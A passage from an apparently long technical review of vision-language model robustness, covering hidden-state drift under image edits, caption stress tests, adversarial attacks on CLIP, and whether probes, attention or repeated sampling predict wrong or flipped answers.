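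The overlay moved the answer's state by 0.037 when the model had to pick from the list, and by 0.180, almost five times as much, when the model saw the same list but could use its own words. Freedom of wording can't fully explain the difference, because the state moved by only 0.078 with the open prompt, which also let the model use its own words. The open prompt lists no options, so "Answer is C" doesn't refer to anything in it. When the options are listed, a model that would otherwise have described the right option might write the letter instead, which would change nearly every token of a short answer.

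The states before the answer avoid this problem because the model has not yet written anything. The overlay moved the state before a multiple-choice answer by 0.082, about 16 times as far as a shift did, so it had a considerable effect before any wording could differ. However, this average still includes flipped trials. The 78% figure also does not apply to this state, because the distance between unrelated images can differ from one state to another.

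Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, also measured movement at the last token of the prompt, to compare states before the output texts diverged. They used 255 pairs of robot scenes in which a simulated smudge on the camera lens had changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer. At the two layers compared in the main analysis, a single direction accounted for 16% to 21% of the total squared movement, compared with 0.6% for random vectors. Because the answer changed in every pair, the result doesn't show whether the state moves in the same direction when the answer stays the same.

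The study also shows how a small internal change can lead to a different text. In one example, the model wrote the same words for two nearly identical images until it chose "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it later recommended different actions. Jung and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens were less than 0.3 apart in probability at 93% of the points where such texts diverged, but at only 12% of other tokens. A slight movement in the hidden states can therefore change which of two harmless, similarly likely phrasings the model picks, and the model then continues from different words.

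This can happen at many points when a model reasons at length before answering. On science questions that need several steps, slight changes in exposure flipped 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, although both models were over 90% accurate on the original images. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B was 47.6%. These rates can't be compared with the SeedBench results, where the models only had to score a list of options.

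### How neighbouring image tokens change

The five hidden states come from the end of the language model. Wani and colleagues also examined the image tokens as they leave the vision encoder. They arranged the tokens in their original grid and measured how much neighbours differ, a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ |z_a − z_b|²

The sum runs over every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent tokens a and b, and z_a and z_b are their vectors.

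For example, a grid of four tokens, each a single number instead of a vector, might have 1, 1 in the top row and 3, 3 in the bottom row. The two side-by-side pairs are equal and the two vertical pairs each differ by 2, so summing the squared differences gives E = 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. If the two right-hand tokens swap places, the rows become 1, 3 and 3, 1, all four pairs differ by 2, and E = 16. The average token is 2 in both grids, so comparing averages would miss the change. But adding 10 to every token of the first grid leaves E at 8, although every token has moved a long way.

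On SeedBench, shifting the image raised the energy by 10 on average and shrinking it raised the energy by 21. Semantic overlays lowered it by 34 and rotation lowered it by 73. The standard deviations ranged from 60 to 100, so the effect varied greatly between images. Wani and colleagues interpret a rise as noise in the local structure and a fall as over-smoothing. The fall under rotation may have a simpler explanation, because turning a picture by 30 degrees can leave blank corners, and neighbouring blank patches will tend to have similar vectors.

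Dirichlet energy is one of the few measures that the paper reports separately for flipped trials, and its changes differ little between flipped and unflipped trials. The paper states that flipped trials have larger deviations, but for rotation the average change was smaller in size in flipped trials (−67) than over all trials (−73). When the average for unflipped trials is calculated from the flip rates, it is within a tenth of a standard deviation of the flipped average for all six kinds of edit.

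The arrangement of the image tokens, as measured by Dirichlet energy, changed about as much when the answer stayed the same as when it flipped. This makes Dirichlet energy a poor sign that an answer has flipped, but the finding offers some support for the paper's title. Among flipped trials, though, the change in energy correlated only weakly with the drift of the later hidden states (0.06 for shifts, 0.07 for rotation and 0.15 for shrinking), so the two measures share at most about 2% of their variation.

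### Broad shapes and fine detail

An image can be broken down into low-frequency waves, which carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high-frequency waves, which carry edges and texture. If VLMs relied mainly on broad shapes, disturbing only the fine detail should have little effect. Wani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 SeedBench questions.

They first added random noise to the low frequencies, the high frequencies or both, at strengths from 1 to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. About half of the answers flipped in each case, which suggests that the model is sensitive to disturbances in both bands. The rate is surprisingly high, given that rotating the whole picture by 30 degrees flipped only 12% of answers, so it is safer to rely on the comparison between bands than on the rate itself.

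In another test, the team removed all frequencies above or below a cutoff and recorded the lowest cutoff at which the answer flipped. The cutoff was lower when they removed the high frequencies, which they take as a sign that fine detail matters. But the two cutoffs are not directly comparable, because removing everything above a low cutoff leaves only a blur, while removing everything below it leaves most of the detail. An answer that flips only once the image is a blur is fairly robust to the loss of fine detail, so the comparison does not clearly support their interpretation.

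They also used a deliberate attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that does the most to change the answer. Changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, the attack changed about 95% of the answers, whether it used all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones.

The noise and attack results count against the idea that VLMs rely only on broad shapes. Wani and colleagues also propose that everyday edits flip answers by misaligning the image's frequencies. A wrap-round shift is the clearest example of such an edit, because it changes the position of each wave but not its strength. Yet shifts flipped fewer answers than any other geometric edit. The shifts were small, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but the experiments don't establish it either.

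The frequency tests also provide the paper's evidence that margins shrink before answers flip. The charts show this for two images in the noise test and two in the removal test. Some shrinking is unavoidable, because a margin that changes gradually has to pass through zero before the answer flips. Measuring how early the decline starts across many images would be more informative.

### False "yes" answers on POPE

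On POPE, instability can improve the answers. When the model wrongly said that an object was present, editing the image sometimes changed its answer to "no". Wani and colleagues regard "no" as the model's default, since it gave that answer to nearly every question when shown a blank image. On their account, a false "yes" depends on weak visual cues, and the model returns to "no" when an edit disrupts them.

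Edits overturned a much larger share of false "yes" answers than of true ones. But wrong answers may have had narrower margins, which would make them easier to flip, and with only two options, every flip of a wrong answer corrects it. Edits also changed some wrong "no" answers to "yes", which a shift towards "no" cannot explain. Overlays and crops tended to create new false "yes" answers.

The team also cites as evidence an average margin of about −0.96 for the flips, which makes "no" about 2.6 times as probable as "yes". If this average covers only answers that had already flipped from "yes" to "no", it has to be negative, so its sign is not evidence of a pull towards the default. The results do show that an edit can reduce false "yes" answers without improving the model's perception. The edit also made the model miss more objects that were present.

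The blank-image answer is also a shaky measure of what a model would say from language alone. As with the blank X-rays, "no" may simply be the correct answer. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tried five replacements for the image on 9,000 POPE questions, using LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| What replaced the image | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| A plain grey image | 0% |
| One average token, computed from many images and repeated | 0.6% |
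| The average of the image's own tokens, repeated | 2.1% |
| Tokens from another image | 27.8% |
| Tokens made up entirely of zeros | 100% |

The questions and the model were the same throughout, yet the supposed default ranged from always "no" to always "yes".

Saha and colleagues also have a more direct way to measure movement towards a default. They used it to study quantization. Let g be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". With two answers, their measure is essentially:

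(g after the change − g originally) / (g with the image replaced − g originally)

A value of 0 means the scores did not move towards the replacement's output, and 1 means they moved all the way there. With the average token as the replacement, four-bit storage moved the scores 0.076 of the way on average, although only 265 of the 9,000 answers flipped. With the grey image as the replacement, the scores moved little or not at all towards its output, with averages from −0.042 to 0.004 across the three parts of POPE.

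Whether the same compressed model seems to drift towards its default therefore depends on which default the tester chooses. A better test of whether edits push a model back towards "no" would be to calculate this ratio for shifted and rotated images, using several replacements.

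## Is a moving hidden state a fault?

A large drift in the hidden state behind an unchanged answer can be read in two ways, and the measured distance is the same under both. The fragility reading is that the movement happened not to affect the readout, and a slightly different edit might have changed the answer. The differentiation reading is that the hidden state reflects a real change in the input, and the model was right to keep its answer.

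Wani and colleagues lean towards the fragility reading. They worry that drift hides an unstable decision boundary, and they suggest training models with a penalty on drift. If the differentiation reading is correct, that penalty could do harm. Suppose someone writes "Spring Fair" across a corner of the butterfly photograph. There are still two butterflies, but a model whose internal states were the same with and without the writing could not report what was written.

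Whether the drift is a fault depends partly on where it occurs. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens have to represent the writing in the image whether or not the question needs it. There is less reason for the last hidden state before the answer to change, because by then the model has processed the question and could leave out writing it doesn't need.

### Same answers, different states

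Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves that a model's answers can't settle questions like this. Write the model as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h turns an input into a hidden state and c turns the state into an answer. Then append some extra information, q(x), to the state and let the readout ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u)

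The new model gives the same answer as the old one to every input, including those nobody has tested. Suppose h gives the same state for the butterfly photograph and all its shifted copies, and q is the horizontal position of the butterflies. Then the old model's state does not drift under shifts, but the new model's does, because q changes. Multiplying q by a large number can make the straight-line drift arbitrarily large, even though the two models' answers are equally fragile.

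In general, a property of the hidden states follows from a model's answers only if every allowed pair of h and c that gives those answers has the property. Drift fails this condition. The argument also counts against the fragility reading, since moving states don't show that the answers are at risk. But it only proves what is possible, and in a real VLM, later layers may well use whatever the earlier ones add.

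### Writing on the image

Wani and colleagues found the largest drift with overlay instructions. This drift is easier to excuse than drift from a shift, because the overlays add words that a capable model should encode. Work on CLIP suggests that encoding text can be partly separate from recognizing objects. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces information about written text in CLIP's image encoder to particular attention heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) distinguishes heads that respond to text from heads that respond to meaning. Turning the text heads' attention away from patches with writing suppressed the reading of text but preserved the perception of objects. Text can therefore cause extra movement in the hidden state while the information about what the picture shows stays intact. This movement is not always harmless, since the word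 "Goose" over a picture of a cat can make CLIP label the cat a goose.

The overlay results for Qwen3-VL-2B also fit a model that compares the overlaid text with the picture. Each image received about three overlays, apparently one for each option the model had not chosen, so when the original answer was wrong, about a third of the overlays named the right option. The published counts imply that the model switched to the right answer in up to 66% of those cases, but to another wrong answer in only about 16% of the cases where the overlay named one. A simpler explanation is that the right option was probably the runner-up more often than the other wrong options were, so a weaker influence from the overlay would have been enough to select it.

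Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, studied a more direct conflict. They gave four VLMs mismatched images and captions, such as an image of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked what either the image or the caption showed. On the Pascal VOC photographs, probes recovered the classes of both the image and the caption with high accuracy after the early layers. Another probe detected whether the two agreed, with accuracy close to 100% in the final layers. So when a model correctly answers "dog", its hidden state can still contain information about the caption's "cat" and the mismatch. Hua and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the model uses the information about the mismatch properly.

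In the same study, the fault was sometimes that the hidden states did not move. The team sorted the hidden states into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the images or the captions. For Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, they matched whichever one the prompt asked about, and the model answered well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, they matched the captions even when the prompt asked about the images, and the model did badly on those prompts. Across models, datasets and prompts, accuracy rose the more the clusters favoured the requested source (r = 0.94). However, asking about the caption instead of the image changes the prompt's meaning, so the answer was supposed to change too.

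### One correct caption and one altered one

Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure movement behind answers that stay correct. Their method, S3E (Structured Semantic Stress Evaluation), shows a model an image with two captions, labelled A and B, and asks which matches better. One caption is correct. The other comes from one of four groups, which we can illustrate with the butterflies:

| Second caption | Example, if the correct caption is "two butterflies on a purple flower" |
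|---|---|
| Altered, so that it is wrong | "two butterflies on a yellow flower" |
| Reworded, with the same meaning (lexical control) | "a pair of butterflies on a purple flower" |
| Another rewording (preserve control) | "two butterflies resting on a flower that is purple" |
| Random, from another image | "a van parked outside a bakery" |

The altered captions change an object, an attribute, a relation or the way the parts of the scene combine. The set has 11,522 of them for 7,838 images, drawn from the public benchmarks Winoground, SugarCrepe and ARO. Five people checked 120 examples and, by majority vote, judged 96.7% of the meaning-preserving captions and 95.0% of the altered ones valid.

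Each item pairs a correct caption with an altered one and appears twice, with the correct caption once as A and once as B. The analysis keeps an item only if the model picked the correct caption both times, which excludes answers that depend on a preference for one letter. Between 79% and 85% of items passed, depending on the model.

The hidden state comes from the last position before the answer. Let h_k be this state when the second caption is of kind k, and let h₊ be a reference state for the correct caption, from the same image, order and layer. The displacement S_k is the cosine distance between h_k and h₊.

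Some displacement is inevitable, because the prompts contain different words. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract the displacement for the reworded caption and average over the two orders:

Excess displacement = ½ Σ (S_altered − S_reworded)

The results for five models are:

| Model | S for reworded caption | S for altered caption | Excess | Excess after margin matching | Altered minus random |
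|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0063 | 0.0254 | 0.0190 | 0.0137 | −0.0156 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0651 | 0.1332 | 0.0681 | 0.0627 | −0.0147 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1362 | 0.2655 | 0.1293 | 0.1405 | 0.0295 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 | 0.0093 | 0.0089 | −0.0016 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0413 | 0.0381 | 0.0247 | −0.0399 |

Altered captions almost certainly move these states further than reworded ones do. The excess ranges from 0.0093 to 0.1293, and all five 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. It was positive for all three sources and all four kinds of alteration.

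The size of the excess is harder to compare between models. Subtracting the shift caused by a reworded caption from the shift caused by an altered one makes Qwen3-VL-8B look about 14 times as sensitive as Gemma-3-4B. Dividing the shifts instead makes Gemma look more sensitive, because an altered caption moved its state roughly 30 times as far as a reworded one, compared with about twice as far for Qwen. Gemma's excess was also the most consistent from item to item, at 5.45 times its standard deviation, compared with 2.85 for Qwen.

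Each result also comes from a single layer, which Zhao and colleagues chose because the response to altered captions was strongest there. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the displacement for altered captions was 0.2655 at the chosen layer but averaged 0.0767 over the top half of the model. The movement is therefore not confined to one layer. But the average is measured relative to the preserve control, without subtracting the effect of wording, so it does not establish how large the excess would be at other layers.

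### Rejecting a caption requires movement

A model has to represent the difference between yellow and purple to reject the yellow flower. We should therefore expect excess displacement in a model that works correctly, and S3E's design makes some of it unavoidable.

Zhao and colleagues leave it unclear what the second caption is in the reference prompt. Suppose it is a copy of the correct caption. Swapping the order then changes nothing, so there is only one reference state, h₊. For the altered caption, the model has to answer A in one order and B in the other. At the last layer, the score for A minus the score for B is (w_A − w_B) · h, so the two states, h₁ and h₂, must lie on opposite sides of the boundary where this is zero. They can't both equal h₊. If m₁ and m₂ are their margins, the distances must satisfy:

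|h₁ − h₊| + |h₂ − h₊| ≥ (m₁ + m₂) / |w_A − w_B|

The more decisively the model rejects the altered caption, the further its final states have to move. A model could have no displacement only if it failed in one of the two orders. The inequality doesn't carry over exactly to the earlier layers that Zhao and colleagues measured, or to a reference prompt that pairs the correct caption with a rewording. But the problem remains, because the reworded caption is also correct and the model doesn't have to decide between the two. Subtracting the reworded displacement therefore removes some of the effect of wording but leaves in the effect of deciding.

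Margin matching was meant to deal with part of this. Zhao and colleagues kept the half of the items for which the margins with the altered and reworded captions were closest, and the excess remained between 0.0089 and 0.1405. But even within that half, the margins could differ by up to 2.3 logits in one model and 8.75 in another, which changes the odds between A and B by factors of about ten and 6,000, respectively. A regression that adjusted for margin and word overlap reduced InternVL3-2B's excess from 0.0381 to 0.0105, though it changed the results for three of the other models much less.

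Random captions make a more informative comparison because the model has to reject them too. Against this control, the excess disappears in four of the five models. The random caption about the bakery moved the state further than the altered one about the yellow flower. If displacement measured fragility, rejecting an entirely unrelated caption would be the more fragile decision, which is hard to believe. However, a random caption also shares fewer words with the correct one, so the comparison isn't clean. Qwen3-VL-8B is the exception, as an altered caption moved its state further than a random one in 85% of items.

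The excess over reworded captions was positive in at least 99.9% of items in every model. Because nearly every correct decision shows this excess, its presence alone can't identify the fragile ones, though its size might.

Zhao and colleagues also pushed hidden states along a direction derived from the main variation among the altered-caption states. This flipped 47% to 48.5% of answers at five of the six layers tested in Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-4B, while a random direction flipped at most 0.5%, so the direction does affect the answer. But we would also expect a rate of nearly half if the direction only separated "A" from "B" and the test used both orders equally, because a push towards A can flip only the B answers. At layer 24 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the layer used for its result in the table, the push flipped just 3.3%.

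Zhao and colleagues concede that a larger displacement "can reflect decision-state differentiation as well as fragility", and they call what they measure "stress sensitivity" instead of instability. Their evidence supports the modest claim that correct answers don't guarantee unchanged internal states, but it gives no reason to think the changes are faults.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

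One test is whether the state has moved towards the runner-up. At the last layer this is easy to calculate. Earlier on it is not, as *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) illustrates with text-only models. For each wrong option j, let m_j be the correct answer's lead over that option, g_j the gradient of that lead, and δ the movement of the hidden state after a rewording. The predicted share of the lead lost is:

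R_j = −(g_j · δ) / m_j

An R_j above 1 predicts that the answer will flip. Halfway through a Qwen model, almost no R_j exceeded 1, even though some answers failed. The largest R_j was also worse at ranking the failures than the original margin alone.

Activation patching avoids the straight-line approximation. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) put hidden states from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different correct answer, then measured how far the scores moved towards the first image's answer. The same method could test drift directly, by putting the state from the photograph with "Spring Fair" on it into the run on the original and checking whether the margin for two butterflies falls. If the margin doesn't change, the difference between the two states didn't matter to that answer at that layer.

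Wani and colleagues treat a shrinking margin as a sign of latent instability. The margin is better evidence than drift, the distance the hidden state moves, because it shows how close the answer came to changing. As Richards damaged road photographs more severely, the drift in CLIP's image vectors grew fairly smoothly, but the hazard score changed much less evenly. A smaller margin is not always a fault, though. If a blur hides half of a wing, the model should become less sure what it is looking at. A large loss of margin is much harder to justify after a two-pixel shift, which hides nothing.

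For geometric edits, one can also ask whether the movement follows a rule. If t shifts an image and f gives its hidden state, the state is equivariant when some fixed operation t̂ satisfies:

f(t(x)) = t̂(f(x))

The shift then changes the state of every image in a predictable way. Invariance is the special case in which t̂ leaves the state unchanged. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) favours representations from which one can recover the transformation, because later tasks may need that information, but argues that equivariance has no value in itself. *SEIS* (2026) introduces separate scores for equivariance and invariance at each layer. A high equivariance score for shifts would suggest that the model encodes position. Movement that no rule could predict from the edit would look more like noise, although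 it too could lie in directions the readout ignores.

The most direct evidence that drift is a sign of fragility would be that answers with more drift fail more often when the edits get stronger or the task changes. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, and they say their results don't prove that items with high displacement will fail in captioning or on other questions.

### When a hidden state is too still

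A hidden state that hardly moves doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. If a model ignored the image, editing the image wouldn't move its hidden state at all. Deliberate attacks on CLIP are a stranger example.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, altered images by tiny amounts chosen to make CLIP misclassify them. They then added random noise, n, to each image x and measured how far CLIP's image vector, f(x), moved relative to its length:

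τ = |f(x + n) − f(x)| / |f(x)|

The attacked images moved less than clean ones under weak noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and suggest that the attack traps the image in a "toxic surrounding", a region of wrong answers that a small disturbance can't move it out of. The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports τ for 16 datasets.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, examined what happens as the noise gets stronger. Their attack changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 and cut CLIP's average accuracy on eight datasets from 76.1% to 0.01%. Under weak noise, the vectors for the attacked images moved slightly less than those for clean images, but under strong noise they moved much more. This reversal also appeared with several other attacks, and when changes to colour and geometry replaced the noise.

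Much of that movement was towards the right answer. When Malik and colleagues added noise of up to 48 brightness levels to every attacked image, CLIP's accuracy on those images recovered from 0.01% to 60.5%, and their vectors moved closer to those of clean images with the same noise. The large internal movement was part of the recovery in this case. Under weak noise, the vectors had stayed still while the answer was wrong.

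Low drift was also a fairly poor sign that an image had been attacked. Xing and colleagues had used unusually low drift under weak noise to decide which images needed a defence. When Malik and colleagues tested this rule, it flagged many clean images by mistake, and accuracy on clean images fell to 61.7%. Flagging images with high drift under stronger noise instead raised that accuracy to 73.2%. Accuracy on attacked images was about 70% under both rules.

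These results may not carry over to ordinary errors in VLMs that generate text. The images came from an optimiser searching for wrong answers, and CLIP only compares vectors rather than generating text. The difference in drift also largely vanished in two versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks. Malik and colleagues also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could look for images that are misclassified but have normal drift at both noise levels.

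## Do internal signals predict which answers will fail?

Drift in a hidden state could be a useful warning, whether or not it is a fault. If answers with more drift are wrong more often, or flip more often under the next edit, a tester can act on the drift without knowing what caused it. The same is true of attention maps, probes and other internal measures. But a model already produces a margin and a confidence along with its answer, and in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, confidence closely tracked stability under image edits. To be a useful warning, an internal measure needs to predict errors or flips better than confidence does, or improve the prediction when combined with it.

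### Scoring a prediction

Most of these studies score predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a measure assigns a score to every answer, and higher scores are supposed to mean safer answers. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

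If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, then the right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for predicting flips instead of errors compares stable answers with flipped ones in the same way.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether answers scored at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A user can't work out from AUROC alone what share of the flagged answers will be wrong, because that also depends on how common errors are.

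### Sharp attention and well-placed attention

People often trust an answer more when the model's attention map is concentrated on part of the picture. Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention that the answer's tokens paid to each image patch and scaled the results to sum to 1. They measured the spread as entropy, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. They also counted how many separate regions the strongest attention formed.

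Neither the number of regions nor entropy predicted whether an answer was right. Across 3,090 answers, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, and the confidence intervals rule out a correlation much beyond 0.05 in either direction. A classifier trained on 11 attention features reached only 52% to 55% accuracy.

Individual answers suggest why. In about 15% of the LLaVA errors that Mann and colleagues examined, the model's attention was concentrated on the right object. For example, the model could attend to a chair and still answer that there was none. In about 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered. Most of those questions were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, so there was no single place to look.

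Attention maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct, but people can't see it by looking at a heatmap. A small network given LLaVA's attention from all 32 layers predicted correctness on POPE with an AUROC of 0.725.

Sadanandan and Behzadan seem at first to have found the opposite. In 200 PadChest examples where radiologists had drawn a box around the finding, they measured the share of a model's attention that fell inside the box. The share averaged 8.4% when rewording flipped the answer and 14.2% when it did not.

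The two results are compatible because the sharpness of attention and its location are separate quantities. If all of a model's attention fell on one patch of the collarbone, it would be as sharp as possible, but none of it would be inside a box around the heart. The studies also predict different outcomes, wrong answers in one and flips in the other.

Box size may explain part of the difference. If attention were spread evenly, a box covering 5% of the picture would receive 5% of the attention. Small findings would therefore tend to score low, and they may also be harder to judge, which would make answers about them more likely to flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the overlap an imperfect proxy and treat it as one signal among several. Measuring it also requires someone to have marked the right region, so it can help explain flips in a test set but can't predict them for a new, unmarked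 X-ray.

### Probes and repeated sampling

In the same study, probes predicted correctness much better than attention did. Mann and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states to predict whether each model's answer was correct, and chose the layer using separate validation data. On POPE, the probe's AUROC was 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL.

Two of these numbers are very high, but they are based on few errors. The POPE set had 1,000 questions, a fifth of them used for testing. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE questions correctly, so it would have gotten only about 25 of the 200 test questions wrong.

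Results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. For LLaVA, a linear probe scored 0.956 on the best layer but only 0.620 on the last. The gap is surprising because the model produces its answer from the last layer.

On yes-or-no questions, the answer itself can help predict errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes". It says "yes" 60 times and is right 47 times, and it says "no" 40 times and is right 37 times. Trusting every "no" more than every "yes" gives an AUROC of 0.63. A probe can easily detect which answer the model is about to give, so 0.5 is too low a baseline here. This difference between "yes" and "no" answers couldn't produce an AUROC of 0.95, but it could account for a good part of PaliGemma's 0.738.

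Mann and colleagues also report results for what they call the truth margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. Its AUROC was 0.72 for LLaVA, 0.70 for PaliGemma and 0.63 for Qwen2-VL, well below the best probes. Unlike the ordinary margin, the truth margin requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to flag likely errors. At the last layer, it should separate right from wrong answers perfectly on a one-word question, because the answer is right exactly when the truth margin is positive. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes beat the ordinary margin, which is the one a user would have.

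The model's confidence in its answer is a fairer baseline for the probe, and it sometimes predicts correctness better, as it did for PaliGemma on VQAv2 and TextVQA. In one example that Mann and colleagues describe in detail, PaliGemma attended sharply to a dog but wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The probe flagged the answer as unreliable, but the model's confidence would have done the same, since it gave "no" a probability of only 54.6%.

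The other strong predictor, agreement between repeated answers, needs no access to the model's internals. The team ran each question ten times with random sampling and recorded the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This agreement score had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, and when all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. Stable output is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct. However, this stability differs from the kind measured in perturbation tests, because the image and question stayed the same.

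For a one-word answer, agreement between samples is largely a rough measure of confidence. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely, and used nucleus sampling, which here keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90% probability. If the software applies these steps in the usual order, a "yes" with an original probability above about 82% will be chosen every time. Answers at 83% and 99.9% would therefore both be unanimous, but the model's confidence distinguishes them in a single run.

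Sampling can provide more information when the answer is longer and the model has several chances to diverge. On counting questions, the models often assigned a probability above 90% to a wrong number. Mann and colleagues report that repeated samples frequently alternated between the wrong count and the right one, so sampling revealed some errors that the models' confidence did not.

### Do probes work on new questions?

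A warning system has to work on questions unlike those used to build it. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes do this in *Grounded or Guessing?*, using five VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B. They trained every probe on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, and tested on 30,514 questions. Of these, 41% were new GQA questions, and the rest came from other sources, including POPE, medical images, financial charts and college-level problems.

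The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with black images (BICR) | Last hidden state before the answer | 0.786 |
| Plain probe | Last hidden state before the answer | 0.766 |
| InternalInspector | Internal states from all layers | 0.749 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states over the written answer | 0.729 |
| Self-Probing | The model's own statement of how sure it is | 0.656 |
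| CCPS | How the final hidden state responds to deliberate disturbance | 0.631 |
| Prompt Ensembles | Confidence collected from several prompts | 0.600 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.557 |

The plain probe scored 0.766, far below the 0.95 or higher that two of the POPE probes reached. The models and tests differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to new questions, but 0.766 is a more realistic guide to how a probe would perform in use. Even that score may overstate how well the probes predict failure. POPE questions are much easier than college-level ones, so a probe could score above 0.5 on the combined test just by recognising which kind of question it had.

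CCPS comes closest to testing whether internal stability predicts correctness. It perturbs the final hidden state in directions chosen to destabilize the answer, then trains a classifier on the effects. Its AUROC ranged from 0.729 for LLaVA-NeXT down to 0.449 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is worse than guessing. A plain probe trained on the unperturbed hidden state predicted correctness better, though the comparison is slightly unfair to CCPS because Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned the probe for this task but kept CCPS's published settings.

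The best method, BICR, uses image removal to train the probe. For every correctly answered training question, the team also ran the model with a solid black image. If c is the probe's confidence with the real image, c₀ its confidence with the black one and γ the required gap between them, the training adds a penalty of:

max(0, γ − (c − c₀))

The penalty disappears once the probe's confidence is at least γ higher with the real image than with the black image. Only training requires the black image, so a user runs the model once per question.

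This improved the average AUROC by 2.1 points over the plain probe, and BICR had the highest AUROC for all five models. Some of the gain may come from tuning, however. Without its two added training terms, BICR should be the same as a plain probe, but it scored 0.753 instead of the expected 0.766. This 1.3-point difference between two versions of the same method makes the 2.1-point gain less clear-cut.

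The table leaves out an important comparison between the probes and the probability that the model gave to its answer in the first place. P(True) and Self-Probing instead have the model judge its own answer in a second step, which it does badly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore show that probes beat asking the model how sure it is, but leave open whether they beat the original probability, which requires no second step.

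### Predicting flips

Errors and flips overlap only partly, so a good predictor of one may be a poor predictor of the other. The workshop paper *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to predict flips without edits. Its method, single-pass consistency prediction, runs a model once and estimates whether the answer would survive rewording or a change of image style. The idea is that consistent examples lie in familiar regions of the model's internal space, while unstable ones deviate in ways that can be detected before the model writes anything.

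The paper finds useful signals in both the hidden states and the output logits. Confidence and margin are computed from the logits, so this result alone doesn't show that hidden states add anything. It does suggest that a single run could replace some of the repeated testing. That would avoid many runs in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which use 27 altered images per item.

A simpler approach is to measure how much the reworded question differs from the original. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with a separate medical language model. The cosine similarity between the two questions averaged 0.966 when the answer flipped and 0.969 when it did not, and the correlation between similarity and flipping was only −0.09. The difference is real but far too small to predict which rewordings will flip the answer.

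Drift inside the model is a more natural candidate. In the driving study by Richards, how closely the drift of CLIP's image vector tracked margin drift, the size of the change in the hazard score, depended on the kind of damage. The full results also show which way the verdicts changed:

| Damage | Rank correlation of drift and margin drift | Verdicts flipped | Hazard missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
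| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Covering part of the picture | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

In the last two columns, a missed hazard is a verdict that changed from hazardous to safe, and a false alarm is one that changed from safe to hazardous.

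Drift predicted flipped verdicts relatively poorly for motion blur and covering, the two kinds of damage that flipped the most. It also has no sign, so it couldn't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, which are very different failures for a car. Motion blur mostly caused missed hazards, while covering mostly caused false alarms.

Even the higher correlations may overstate how well drift predicts changes in the hazard score for individual photographs. They combine five strengths of damage, and stronger damage tends to increase both the drift and the change in the score. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if drift couldn't predict which of two photographs with the same damage would have the larger change. Richards also didn't compare drift with the most obvious alternative predictor, the distance of the original hazard score from zero, which acts as its margin.

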